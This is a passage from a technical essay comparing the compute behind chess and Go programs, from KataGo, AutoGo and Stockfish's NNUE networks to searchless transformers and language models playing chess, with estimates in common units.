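| KataGo's mix of full and fast searches | fast searches took 43% of the search effort but supplied no main training examples |
| Predicting how much search each position needs | closer agreement with deep searches, but 60 to 100 Elo points weaker after training |
| Stopping a search once more of it seemed unnecessary | 14% fewer simulations, but training cycles only 3% shorter |
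| Merging positions reached by different move orders | under 0.2% of evaluations saved, and search 8% slower |
| Storing network outputs for reuse | about 1% of lookups succeeded, and the program was slightly faster without it |
| Attention layers, as in a transformer | slightly better predictions at less than half the speed |
| A larger network late in training | no clear gain in strength |

KataGo's mix of fast and full searches is the most instructive failure in chess, because it needs no knowledge of Go and had saved KataGo more than a quarter of its training time. Braun thinks it didn't help in chess because chess games are shorter and their results easier to learn, so extra games were less useful than fully searched moves. The fast searches also finished early and left the GPUs partly idle. KataGo's general factor of 3.6 may therefore not carry over to chess, since even methods that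 use no facts about a game can depend on its properties.

Some failures harmed training before Braun found them. An earlier version left the late stages of very long games out of the training data, to keep their noisy positions from dominating it, and searched those positions less deeply. The program then failed to finish won games, and about 30% of its games reached the length limit, which made its training data even worse. Another time, the training software switched to a larger network because it had a lower training error, although it played about 270 Elo points worse than the network it replaced.

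### Go for a few thousand dollars

A Go AI was also rebuilt at low cost in 2026. Jang's *AutoGo* reports a 77% win rate against one of the strongest KataGo networks, released that April. Anthropic's model Claude wrote code and ran the experiments, with feedback from a person. In *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview published in May, Jang said that AI-written code had reduced a project that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars to "a few thousand dollars of rented compute".

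The program also has a 9 × 9 version, but the test against KataGo consisted of 104 games on the full 19 × 19 board. The 77% score corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo points, with a 95% interval of roughly 140 to 300. But Jang gives no search settings for either program. Doubling the search adds about 200 points in Go, so a modest difference in settings could account for the whole lead.

The winning network was probably not trained from scratch. AutoGo's description says it was trained from self-play, but the code for a run that used only self-play dates from 26 April, 20 days after the test. The advice in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview was to start with human games or self-play games from an open-source Go program, because searching is pointless until the network can judge finished positions. AutoGo also borrowed ideas from KataGo's design, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of reaching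 the same strength without KataGo.

The training took 3,000 GPU-hours by a preliminary count, compared with about 12,000 for KataGo in 2019. The newer GPUs are rated at roughly three to four times the speed of the V100s used for KataGo, so the two projects may have used similar amounts of compute.

### Better algorithms, cheaper chips or hindsight

KataGo used the same kind of hardware as ELF, so none of that saving came from newer chips. In chess, both the amount of compute and its price fell. The table compares Braun's run with AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run, pricing AlphaZero's 45,000 chip-hours at the 2018 rate of $6.50.

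| | AlphaZero, 2017 | Braun, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations in self-play | 3.2 trillion | 100 billion | 32 |
| FLOP per evaluation | 3.0 billion | 0.6 billion | 5 |
| Self-play compute (FLOP) | 10^22 | 6 × 10^19 | 160 |
| Rental cost | $290,000 | $43 | 6,800 |
| Cost per 10^18 FLOP | $29 | $0.72 | 40 |

Better chips account for only part of the factor of 40. The 2018 price was for a newer TPU than the ones that played most of AlphaZero's games, and it included Google's profit, while gaming cards are among the cheapest to rent. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic also made each operation cheaper.

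The factor of 160 overstates the saving at equal strength, because AlphaZero became much stronger than Braun's program. After four hours of training, AlphaZero matched Stockfish 8 when using about 80,000 searches per move against Stockfish's 70 million or so positions. With a similar number of searches, Braun's program matched Stockfish 13 examining 200,000 positions per move. Stockfish 13 needs fewer positions than Stockfish 8 to play equally well, but surely not 350 times fewer, since even the much older Stockfish 3 needed only 32 times Stockfish 13's compute. AlphaZero must therefore have passed Braun's program within its first four hours of training, which took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The saving at that level was less than 70-fold, and possibly far less.

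The benefit of learning from earlier mistakes is harder to measure, but KataGo's first two long runs, only months apart, give an example. Jane Street reports that the second run surpassed the first, which had lasted a week, in just over three days on slightly less hardware, after major bug fixes and minor optimisations. These changes roughly halved the training time without a new chip or major new method.

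Later developers also knew from the start that self-play from random moves works, roughly how large a network it needs and how many simulations to run. DeepMind had to find this out by experiment. Some later developers could also reuse games from earlier training. In March 2026 a contributor trained a strong new KataGo network mostly on the project's public data, with a new optimiser. Braun generated every training game from scratch, but the $43.20 covers only the final run, not the evaluation matches, four earlier training campaigns or the experiments with ideas that failed.

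## Small neural networks inside conventional chess engines

AlphaZero's network needs billions of operations to evaluate one position. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu published a much smaller kind of network for shogi programs that run on ordinary processors. He called it NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it followed the shogi program Bonanza, which had separate tables of piece values for each location of the king. Stockfish adopted NNUE as its evaluation function in August 2020 and kept its alpha-beta search.

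### Why the network is cheap to run

cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the first version. The network receives the position twice, once from each player's side, as a list of 41,024 entries that are either 0 or 1. Each entry stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece other than kings, there are 40,960 combinations. The other 64 entries have no use in chess and are apparently left over from the shogi version.

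A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 entries in each list are 1. The first layer stores 256 weights for every entry and adds up the weights of the entries that are 1, which gives 256 totals per side. When a piece moves, the program takes the totals from the previous position, subtracts the weights for the piece's old square and adds those for its new square. For a capture, it also subtracts the weights for the captured piece. The program recomputes a player's totals from scratch only when that player's king moves.

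The 512 totals then go through three small layers with 32, 32 and 1 outputs. For an ordinary move without a capture, the arithmetic is as follows, counting a multiplication and an addition separately:

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the totals | 2 sides × 2 changes × 256 | 1,024 |
| Second layer | 512 × 32 × 2 | 32,768 |
| Third layer | 32 × 32 × 2 | 2,048 |
| Output | 32 × 2 | 64 |
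| Total | | about 36,000 |

AlphaZero's network needed about 80,000 times as many operations per position as the small network. Most of the small network's reduction in computation comes from skipping the zeros in its two input lists. Multiplying out both lists in full would take 42 million operations, while skipping the zeros lowers the count to about 50,000. Updating the first-layer totals after each move, instead of adding up all 30 pieces again, lowers it only to about 36,000. This updating became more important later, when Stockfish's developers made the first layer much wider.

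The network also uses only small integers, with 16 bits for each weight in the first layer and 8 bits in the others. Modern processors have vector instructions that apply the same operation to many small numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction can add 16 of the 16-bit numbers, so the 1,024 additions take 64 instructions. A graphics card would help little, because alpha-beta search usually needs one position's score before it can choose the next position, and sending each position to the card would take longer than evaluating it on the processor.

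### What Stockfish gained and what it lost in speed

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests against the handcrafted evaluation. In 60,000 games with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, the NNUE version scored 63%, a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads, it led by 89 points. Both leads have a margin of error of about two points.

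The two versions had equal time, so these figures already account for the slower search. Copeland also reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the search speed on a large machine fell from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million. If doubling the thinking time adds 30 to 60 points, as it did for Stockfish 8 on fairly fast hardware, the handcrafted version would have needed roughly three to eight times as long per move to catch up.

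At first Stockfish kept its handcrafted evaluation alongside the neural network. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a change later in August 2020 made the program use the network only when material was fairly balanced, which made it up to 10% faster. The developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in July 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted on Lichess.

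Since then, the developers have repeatedly accepted a slower search in return for better evaluation. In one such change, a network twice as large made Stockfish 15% to 20% slower but 22 points stronger in ten-second games, according to the programmers' notes reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606* (2021). In 60-second games it added only six points, though 88% of those games were draws.

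The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. The Stockfish announcement rates it up to 44 points above version 18 but gives no parameter count for its network. The first network had 10.5 million parameters. Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a source file from before a redesign in late 2025, describes a larger one. That network mirrored the board so that the king was always on the same half, which left 32 possible king squares, and it counted the two kings as an eleventh kind of piece. This gave 32 × 64 × 11 = 22,528 entries per side. The first layer produced 3,072 totals per side, so it had about 69 million weights.

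The redesign added "threat inputs", entries for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) correspond to gains from these inputs of about two to four points in the main short and long tests, but 14 on ARM processors, the type used in phones.

The benefit can also depend on thinking time. In August 2026 the developers adopted a network that was slower to evaluate because its intermediate results contained fewer zeros. In the games listed by Next Chess Move, it was about half a point weaker than the old network in short games and nearly two points stronger in the longest ones. These differences are tiny, but they are direct evidence of adaptation to hardware, because the developers chose the network that was better with more compute. On a slow computer, the engine may play slightly worse after the change.

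### The compute behind the training data

The network learns to predict the score a deeper search would give, so developers need a very large number of positions with such scores. For the first networks, Stockfish searched the positions with its handcrafted evaluation. Later networks learned from searches that used NNUE. cp4space points out that producing this data takes orders of magnitude more compute than training on it, because each score requires thousands of evaluations.

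The May 2021 network was trained on 64 billion positions, which Stockfish had scored by searching eight to ten plies deep. If each search took 1,000 to 10,000 evaluations of 36,000 operations each, scoring the positions took roughly 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 operations. Training the network took much less computation. According to the Stockfish 14 announcement, a new program could train a good network on a graphics card in a couple of hours. At 10 trillion operations per second, two hours is about 7 × 10^16 operations.

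Testing also used a lot of compute. Before accepting the May 2021 network, the developers ran about 110,000 games, some with eight threads. If each game lasted 60 moves, the games took up to 25,000 core-hours. At a million positions per second per core, that is around 3 × 10^18 operations, about the same as the lower estimate for producing the scores. In *The future of computer chess*, a 2025 TalkChess discussion, John Kominek wrote that the developers use what is effectively a supercomputer cluster to build a program for desktops and phones, and that Stockfish would not exist in its present form if they had only had phones to work on.

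Leela Chess Zero then became a source of data that took much more compute to produce. Stockfish 14 combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. Version 18 could use over 100 billion positions from Leela, and a strong Leela network rescored hundreds of billions for version 19.

The compute needed to score 100 billion such positions depends on how Leela scored them. If Leela's network was the size of AlphaZero's and evaluated each position once, the total would be about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. If each position came from a self-play game with 800 simulations per move, the total would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, close to that of AlphaGo Zero's entire long training run. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the highest estimate of the compute used to produce the 2021 scores.

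How much of this to count depends on whether the developers started from nothing, as it does for AlphaZero's self-play games. Stockfish's developers did not start from nothing, because volunteers had already generated games to train Leela. Each program's total can correctly include all of these games, but adding the two totals would count them twice.

Leela's data cannot explain the gain of 2020, because Stockfish's networks learned from its own searches then, as did the May 2021 network. A fair compute estimate for Stockfish 12 can therefore leave Leela out. For current versions, an estimate that leaves Leela out would be far too low, but one that counts all of Leela's self-play would probably be too high. The developers call the shared data essential to the progress in version 14 but do not report how many points it added, so its share of Stockfish's strength is unknown.

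### Old processors and very small programs

Large networks are poorly suited to old computers. Michael Hippke, who estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 486, also estimated in *Measuring hardware overhang* that Leela would play at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium. He found that Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute.

A factor of two is surprisingly small. At one operation per clock cycle, a 200 MHz processor would need 15 seconds to evaluate one position with a network the size of AlphaZero's, or 12 positions in a three-minute move. The network's 24 million weights would take up 94 MB at 32 bits each, more memory than most computers of that time had. Hippke's figure probably describes a much smaller network, and he warned that old machines may be unable to run some networks.

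NNUE removes most, but not all, of this problem. Stockfish's first network is 21 MB, which could just fit in memory. Judging by Hippke's benchmarks, Stockfish 8 used about 12,000 clock cycles per position on a Pentium. The original Pentium had no vector instructions, so an NNUE evaluation would add up to 36,000 cycles and make the search nearly four times slower. On modern processors, NNUE only halved the speed. At the Pentium's level of compute, the slowdown would lower Stockfish 8's rating by almost 200 Elo points. The better evaluation added perhaps 120 to 150 points at an equal number of positions, so the 2020 network might well have made Stockfish weaker on a Pentium.

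This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The search does not evaluate every position, and a good evaluation may be worth more when the search is shallow. But a multiplication on a Pentium took more than one cycle. Lichess reported a similar problem in web browsers in 2021, where NNUE was disproportionately slow until programmers found a way to use vector instructions. The Stockfish 18 announcement says the program is stronger than any human even on "older or low-end hardware", but does not specify how old.

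A programmer writing for a Pentium could also choose a smaller network. In Stockfish's first design, the layers after the first accounted for 97% of the operations. Hugging Face's *renegade net 36* describes a network, built for another chess engine, that has no middle layers. Its 17.2 million parameters imply about 1,600 totals per side, so an ordinary move takes around 13,000 operations. With 256 totals per side, the same design would need about 2,000 operations, a small addition to the 12,000 cycles that Stockfish 8 already used. It would evaluate positions less accurately than Stockfish's network, but the search would keep most of its speed.

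A 2024–25 contest on the competition site Kaggle set tight limits on memory and program size for chess programs. Networks can be made much smaller to meet such limits. If the first layer ignores the king's location, it has only 768 entries, one for each kind of piece on each square. With 32 totals and 8-bit weights, that layer takes up 25 KB, about 1/850 the size of Stockfish's entire first network. An engine with such a small network would have to rely more on search.

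### Two methods in one program

In the TalkChess discussion, Thorsten Czub argued that neural networks became important in chess only because graphics cards are so powerful. Uri Blass replied that Stockfish does not use a graphics card. Both have a point, because Stockfish runs on an ordinary processor but its network is trained on data that Leela's volunteers produced on graphics cards. Kominek thought the contributions of hardware and software could not be fully separated, since each had made the other's advances possible.

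Neural networks replaced the handcrafted evaluation function in conventional chess programs, but alpha-beta search survived and still benefits from decades of improvements. The usual account, in which self-play networks replaced these programs entirely, therefore fits the evidence poorly. Leela also began with Stockfish's code for generating legal moves. Stockfish 19 fits neither the conventional category nor AlphaZero's. The self-play behind its training data may have taken more than 10^23 FLOP, but Stockfish's first network needed only about 36,000 operations per position, compared with billions for AlphaZero.

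## Strong chess from transformers that do not search

Stockfish's network is small so that the search can use it millions of times per second. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) instead trained transformers large enough to play well without search. Some self-play networks could already do this to a degree, although their developers had trained them to guide a search. Without search, KataGo's newer networks play like a weak professional, and Braun's chess network has a rating of 1,658.

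The training positions came from 10 million games on the chess server Lichess, most of them between people of widely varying strength. Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in each of the 530 million different positions. The training data did not include which moves the players had chosen.

### Three prediction targets

The researchers compared three things a network could learn to predict. The first is the value of a move. The network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the winning chances that Stockfish gives the move. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the best. The second is the value of a position. The program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest predicted winning chances. The third is the move Stockfish prefers. Predicting it is known as behavioural cloning and needs only one evaluation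 per turn.

| Target | Evaluations per move | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | about 29 | 492 | 252 |
| Value of each position | about 29 | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's preferred move | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These ratings come from small networks with 9 million parameters. Predicting move values worked best mainly because each position provides about 29 training examples instead of one. With equal numbers of examples, the two kinds of value prediction were about equally good. Cloning stayed 250 points behind, probably because it learns only from the best move and gets no information about how good the other moves are.

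### Size, data and strength

The main networks predicted move values. In a tournament among the programs, the networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters reached Elo ratings of 2007, 2224 and 2299, a gain of about 200 points for every tenfold increase in size. More data also helped networks of every size. Networks with 7 million parameters or more began to memorise their training examples when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000.

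The largest network earned a rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games (games lasting a few minutes) against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than those of the World Chess Federation, so this does not show that the program is stronger than Kasparov, who was rated 2851. Blitz also favours the program, because people play better with more time and it does not.

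Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299. The researchers suggest three reasons: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups meet too rarely for their ratings to be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more reliably than people do. In most of the games it lost to programs, one such blunder explained the loss.

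Other weaknesses follow from the design. The network receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When it is winning, it may switch between plans without carrying out either, because a checkmate in three moves and one in five both count as a 100% chance of winning. It also depends on having been trained on similar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces at the start, the smallest network's Lichess rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

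### The compute behind one move

The network reads a position and a candidate move as 79 tokens, roughly one for each character of a written description of the board. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a move takes about

2 × 270 million × 79 × 29 ≈ 1.2 trillion FLOP.

AlphaZero needs about 3 billion FLOP per evaluation, so 400 simulations also come to 1.2 trillion. Ruoss and colleagues included AlphaZero with 400 simulations in their tournament, and it reached a rating of 2502, about 200 points above their largest network. In this case, leaving out the search saved time but not operations. A move took 57 milliseconds on average instead of 293, presumably because the network can evaluate all the legal moves at once, whereas each simulation in a search depends on the earlier ones.

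The transformer compares even less favourably with Stockfish 16, the engine it was trained to imitate. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position, and reached 2706 in the tournament. Assuming a million positions per second and 36,000 operations for each, it used roughly 5 × 10^10 operations per move played, less than a twentieth of what the transformer used. The figure of 36,000 comes from a smaller network than Stockfish 16's, so the true difference is somewhat smaller.

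### What the labels cost

Scoring 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each takes 766 million seconds, or about 24 years on one processor. A thousand processors could do it in nine days. At the same rate as above, the scoring takes around 3 × 10^19 operations. Spending ten times as long on each move did not clearly help. Small networks trained on the slower labels solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 84.0% for those trained on the faster labels.

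Training the largest network took far more compute than labelling its data. It ran for 10 million steps of 4,096 examples, each costing about as much as three evaluations:

3 × 43 billion × 4,096 × 10 million ≈ 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is nearly 200 times the compute used to produce the labels, whereas in AlphaZero self-play took almost all the compute. It is about half of AlphaZero's whole training run, and slightly more than AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish 8. Training a strong network to copy a strong engine therefore still took a lot of compute, at least with this design. The total also excludes the compute used to create Stockfish's own network, which was probably trained in part on Leela's self-play games.

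### Is it really without search?

Checking every legal move is arguably a search one ply deep. Ruoss and colleagues concede this for the version that predicts position values, since it has to work out the position after each move. They use "without search" only for the other two versions, which never make a move on an internal board, and point out that none of the networks examines sequences of moves.

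The difference may not matter much in practice, because looking one ply ahead adds little to a good network's strength. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) found that their network was only 38 points stronger when it evaluated the position after every legal move than when it directly played its first choice.

A more serious objection is that the network's knowledge came from search. Stockfish labelled each of its 15.3 billion training examples by looking many moves ahead. Stockfish also helped during play. If the network gave all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them, to keep the network from switching between winning plans without finishing the game. This affects only games that are already won, but finishing them off is part of playing strength.

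The researchers openly acknowledge the teacher's role, and describe their aim as finding out whether a network can approximate a search algorithm. The final version of the paper was retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. This title describes the work better, because to amortise a cost is to spread it over many later uses, and the planning took place before the games began.

### Leela's transformer networks

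Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) developers had been working on transformers since 2022. In their older networks, information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1. A transformer can connect the two squares directly, but it has to learn which squares are relevant to each other. The developers represented the board as 64 tokens, one per square, and added a way for the network to learn distances suited to chess, so that squares a bishop's or knight's move apart could count as close.

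Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that BT4, with 191 million parameters, was 270 Elo points stronger without search than the best older network. BT4 needed about 15 billion FLOP per position, compared with 25 billion for the older network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, again without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2100, though this shows only that it was stronger than that player.

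Shortly after DeepMind's study appeared, Lc0 (2024) tested its networks on 1,000 puzzles of similar difficulty. BT4's first choices were correct more often than the moves DeepMind's network chose after checking every legal move. Monroe and Chalmers, who work on Leela's networks, then played each of their own networks against DeepMind's largest for 1,000 games. The table converts their results to the scale used in DeepMind's tournament. Operation counts in the table treat multiplications and additions as separate operations and assume 29 legal moves.

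| Program | Evaluations per move | Billion FLOP per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network, first choice | 1 | 3 | 1620 |
| AlphaZero's network, every legal move | 29 | 90 | 1853 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 | 1,200 | 2502 |
| DeepMind's transformer, 270 million parameters | 29 | 1,200 | 2299 |
| Leela-style transformer, 6 million | 1 | 0.4 | 2105 |
| Leela-style transformer, 240 million | 1 | 26 | 2347 |
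| Leela-style transformer, 240 million, every legal move | 29 | 740 | 2385 |

The larger Leela-style network slightly outplayed DeepMind's with nearly 50 times fewer operations. Even the small one was almost 500 points stronger than AlphaZero's network playing its first-choice move. Training replaced search during play in these networks, since 26 billion FLOP would have covered only about nine AlphaZero simulations, and AlphaZero's network was still rated 1853 after 29 evaluations.

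However, producing the training data took a lot of search. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million self-play games of about 200 positions each, in which an earlier transformer had searched 600 nodes per move. If every node required a new evaluation of about 8 billion FLOP, the games took around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than AlphaGo Zero's long run. The larger network trained on only about 15 billion of these 100 billion positions. On the same assumption, the searches for those positions took nearly 8 × 10^22 FLOP, while adjusting the network's weights took little more than 10^21.

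The best result from a single evaluation in the table is still more than 100 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, even though AlphaZero uses a much weaker network. Leela's developers still use search in competition. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Leela was rated 3444 on the CCRL list in April 2026, and Stockfish was rated 3652.

### Adding search to a language model

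DeepMind later added search back in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024). The paper's 2.7-billion-parameter model uses the architecture of Google's Gemini language models but was trained only on written descriptions of games. It writes out the legal moves with a value for each and keeps track of the board itself. Unlike the earlier model, it can finish won games without Stockfish's help, though its training values again came from Stockfish.

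In the external version, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for each new position. The estimated ratings were:

| Simulations per move | Elo | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 12 minutes |

From 100 simulations upwards, each tenfold increase added about 170 rating points. The ratings are anchored to CCRL's blitz list, but Schultz and colleagues warn that they are not accurate, because the program is far too slow for blitz. It ran fewer than three simulations per second, while AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second.

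In the internal version, the model carries out the search itself. In a single response, it writes a small tree of moves and replies as text, evaluates the positions at the end, and works back to choose a move. In one example, it first preferred a move that did not win, then looked one step further along three lines and found the only winning move. It played better when the researchers let it write a larger tree. A longer response takes more operations, so this search also counts as play compute, even though no separate search program runs.

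### General-purpose language models

Models trained mainly on ordinary text have been much weaker at chess. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on millions of written games, after which it produced plausible moves. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text, and it reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. They left out the newer GPT-4 because it had struggled in earlier tests to finish a game without an illegal move. Saplin, in *Can a Large Language Model play chess*, found that chat models could not beat an opponent that moved at random.

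In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle held a public knockout tournament between eight general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Opus. OpenAI's o3 won. Each match had at most four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, so luck could easily have decided a match. Chessdom reports that the organisers based their ranking on more than 40 matches between each pair of models, which played from text alone, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal.

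By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes them as much stronger than the previous generation. Before they move, they reason in text about factors such as king safety and pawn structure.

This reasoning can take far more compute than a searchless transformer uses. Google and OpenAI have not published the sizes of these models, but a model that used 100 billion parameters for each token and wrote 10,000 tokens before moving would need 2 × 10^15 FLOP for the move, at two operations per parameter per token. That is about 1,600 times as many as DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network uses, and slightly more than the highest estimate for a three-minute move by Deep Blue.

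In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. Much more capable models have appeared since, so this may be out of date. Specialised training can make up for a model's small size. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters that played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models.

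A language model's strong chess rating may also come from a chess network inside it. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model that plays at a rating of 2697 and explains its moves. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), Queen processes the board through a network taken from Leela, which is rated 2987 on its own. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

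## How much compute each shift saved, in common units

How large a change of method looks depends on how one counts compute. The table compares AlphaZero's 2017 self-play training run for chess with Braun's 2026 run on eight gaming graphics cards.

| Unit | AlphaZero | Braun | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions searched in self-play | 3.2 trillion | 100 billion | 32 |
| Energy | 9,400 kWh | 210 kWh | 45 |
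| Chip-hours | 45,000 | 480 | 94 |
| Operations | 10^22 | 6 × 10^19 | 160 |
| Rental price | $290,000 | $43 | 6,800 |

The energy figures are rough. DeepMind's figure for AlphaGo Lee works out at about 210 watts per TPU, and the AlphaZero estimate assumes this includes the rest of the server. Braun's cards are rated at 220 watts each. Epoch AI's formula multiplies rated power by 1.82 for the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the data centre.

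### What each unit hides

Positions are the easiest unit to count because most programs report them. But Stockfish 8 used a few thousand instructions per position, while AlphaGo Zero used 33 billion FLOP. Because the work per position can differ by a factor of ten million, position counts are safe only for comparing a program with itself.

Instruction counts are a suitable unit for comparing programs that run on ordinary processors, but on modern processors a single vector instruction can do many calculations. Stockfish's first neural network halved the search speed, yet the program needed only between an eighth and a third of the processor time to play at the same strength. It may not have saved any arithmetic operations. The network added about 36,000 small-integer operations to the few thousand instructions per position, so at equal strength the new version used between half and four times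 as many operations as the old one.

Compute for neural networks is usually measured in FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, though it needs far less circuitry. A FLOP count also doesn't show whether a program could have used the operations. Stockfish 8, for example, could not have used a TPU's 92 trillion operations per second.

Chip-hours don't account for how fast the chips were or how busy they were. Braun's cards averaged about 35 trillion operations per second, while AlphaZero's much older TPUs averaged about 60 trillion because they ran closer to their rated speed. It is also easy to count the wrong chips. Plaat lists AlphaGo Zero's original training hardware as 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers, but these adjusted the network. Playing the games took nearly all the compute and ran on at least 2,000 TPUs.

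Special-purpose hardware is more energy-efficient. Hsu estimated that a Deep Blue chip used about one watt. If 480 of these chips did work equivalent to 8 trillion instructions per second, they did 17 to 50 times as much work per joule as the server processors that ran Stockfish against AlphaZero two decades later. Hsu thought that a redesigned chip could examine 30 million positions per second, and that a desktop computer with such a chip might beat the world champion. This would have saved energy and money without a better algorithm.

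Price depends on the market and on what the buyer wants. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of leading chess systems peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997, then fell as the desire for cheaper systems prevailed. They also found that published price indexes for computing did not even roughly fit the systems in their data, so they estimated prices from what the systems had cost.

### Deep Blue and a 486

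Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz Intel 486, which runs at about 70 million instructions per second. By Hsu's estimate, Deep Blue did the equivalent of 8 trillion. With equal time per move, the ratio is

8 trillion / 70 million ≈ 114,000.

Supercomputer rankings list Deep Blue at a much lower speed, about 11 billion FLOP per second, based on a benchmark in which the host computer solves systems of linear equations. This speed is plausible for the host, which had 30 processors running at 120 MHz. Each could complete up to four floating-point operations per cycle, for a combined maximum of 14.4 billion per second. Dividing 11 billion by the 486's 70 million instructions per second gives a ratio of only about 160, which understates Deep Blue's speed advantage because it leaves out the chess chips, which examined more than 99% of the positions,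 and mixes FLOP with instructions. A 486 could probably manage only a few million FLOP per second, so running the same benchmark on both computers would give a ratio in the thousands.

*Measuring hardware overhang* compares Stockfish 8 with the best engines that ran on ordinary computers in each period, and puts the largest gap at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years. Ten years of hardware progress multiplies compute by 32 if speed doubles every two years, by about 100 if it doubles every 18 months, and by about 1,000 if it doubles every year.

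Which ratio to use depends on the question. The ratio of 114,000 measures how much more computing it takes to imitate Deep Blue in software than to play as well. Hippke's range of 100 to 1,000 and the 10- to 50-fold reduction from direct comparisons with mid-1990s engines both measure how much chess software improved on ordinary computers. The ratio of 160 compares a PC with the part of Deep Blue that did little of the chess computation, so it is only a coincidence that it looks like a moderate estimate of software progress.

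Much of the gap between 114,000 and Hippke's range comes from generous assumptions about Deep Blue. Using the developers' lowest estimate of instructions per position and Deep Blue's average speed in the match reduces the ratio by a factor of about 25, to around 4,600. Excluding duplicate positions that a single processor would have skipped lowers it to roughly 3,000. The 486 estimate could also be too low by a factor of ten after corrections for the rating scale and the inefficiency of old processors, which would reduce the ratio to about 300. The saving relative to Deep Blue is therefore between a few hundredfold and 100,000-fold.

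### The cases side by side

In the next table, an instruction and a FLOP each count as one operation. This could be wrong by a factor of ten for programs that use vector instructions. The chess and Go ratings are on different scales, and the chess ratings come from several sources.

| Program | Strength | Operations per move | Training operations | Largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 3 minutes | about 2850 | 6 × 10^13 to 1.4 × 10^15 | negligible | instructions per position |
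| Stockfish 8 on a 1990s PC | about 2850 | 10^10 to 10^11 | test games only | rating scale |
| Braun's program, 700 searches | about 2850 among engines | 6 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^19 to 10^20 | rating scale |
| DeepMind's transformer, no search | 2895 in blitz against people | 1.2 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^21 | strength in slow games |
| Stockfish 8 on 44 cores, 3 minutes | champion engine of 2016 | 2 to 5 × 10^13 | test games only | instructions per cycle |
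| AlphaZero, 3 minutes | 52 Elo above Stockfish 8 | 3 × 10^16 | 10^22 | length of training games |
| Stockfish with its first network, 3 minutes | 90 Elo above the handcrafted version | 4 × 10^14 | perhaps 10^19 | searches behind the training data |
| MoGo on 800 processors, 2009 | strong amateur | 10^14 | negligible | processor speed, time per move |
| AlphaGo Fan, 5 seconds | 3144 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^20 | speed of the GPUs |
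| AlphaGo Zero, no search | 3055 | 3.3 × 10^10 | 1.5 to 3.3 × 10^23 | length of training games |
| AlphaGo Zero, 5 seconds | 5185 | 3 × 10^14 | 1.5 to 3.3 × 10^23 | length of training games |
| KataGo in 2019, 1,600 positions | superhuman | 2.7 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^21 | comparison with ELF OpenGo |

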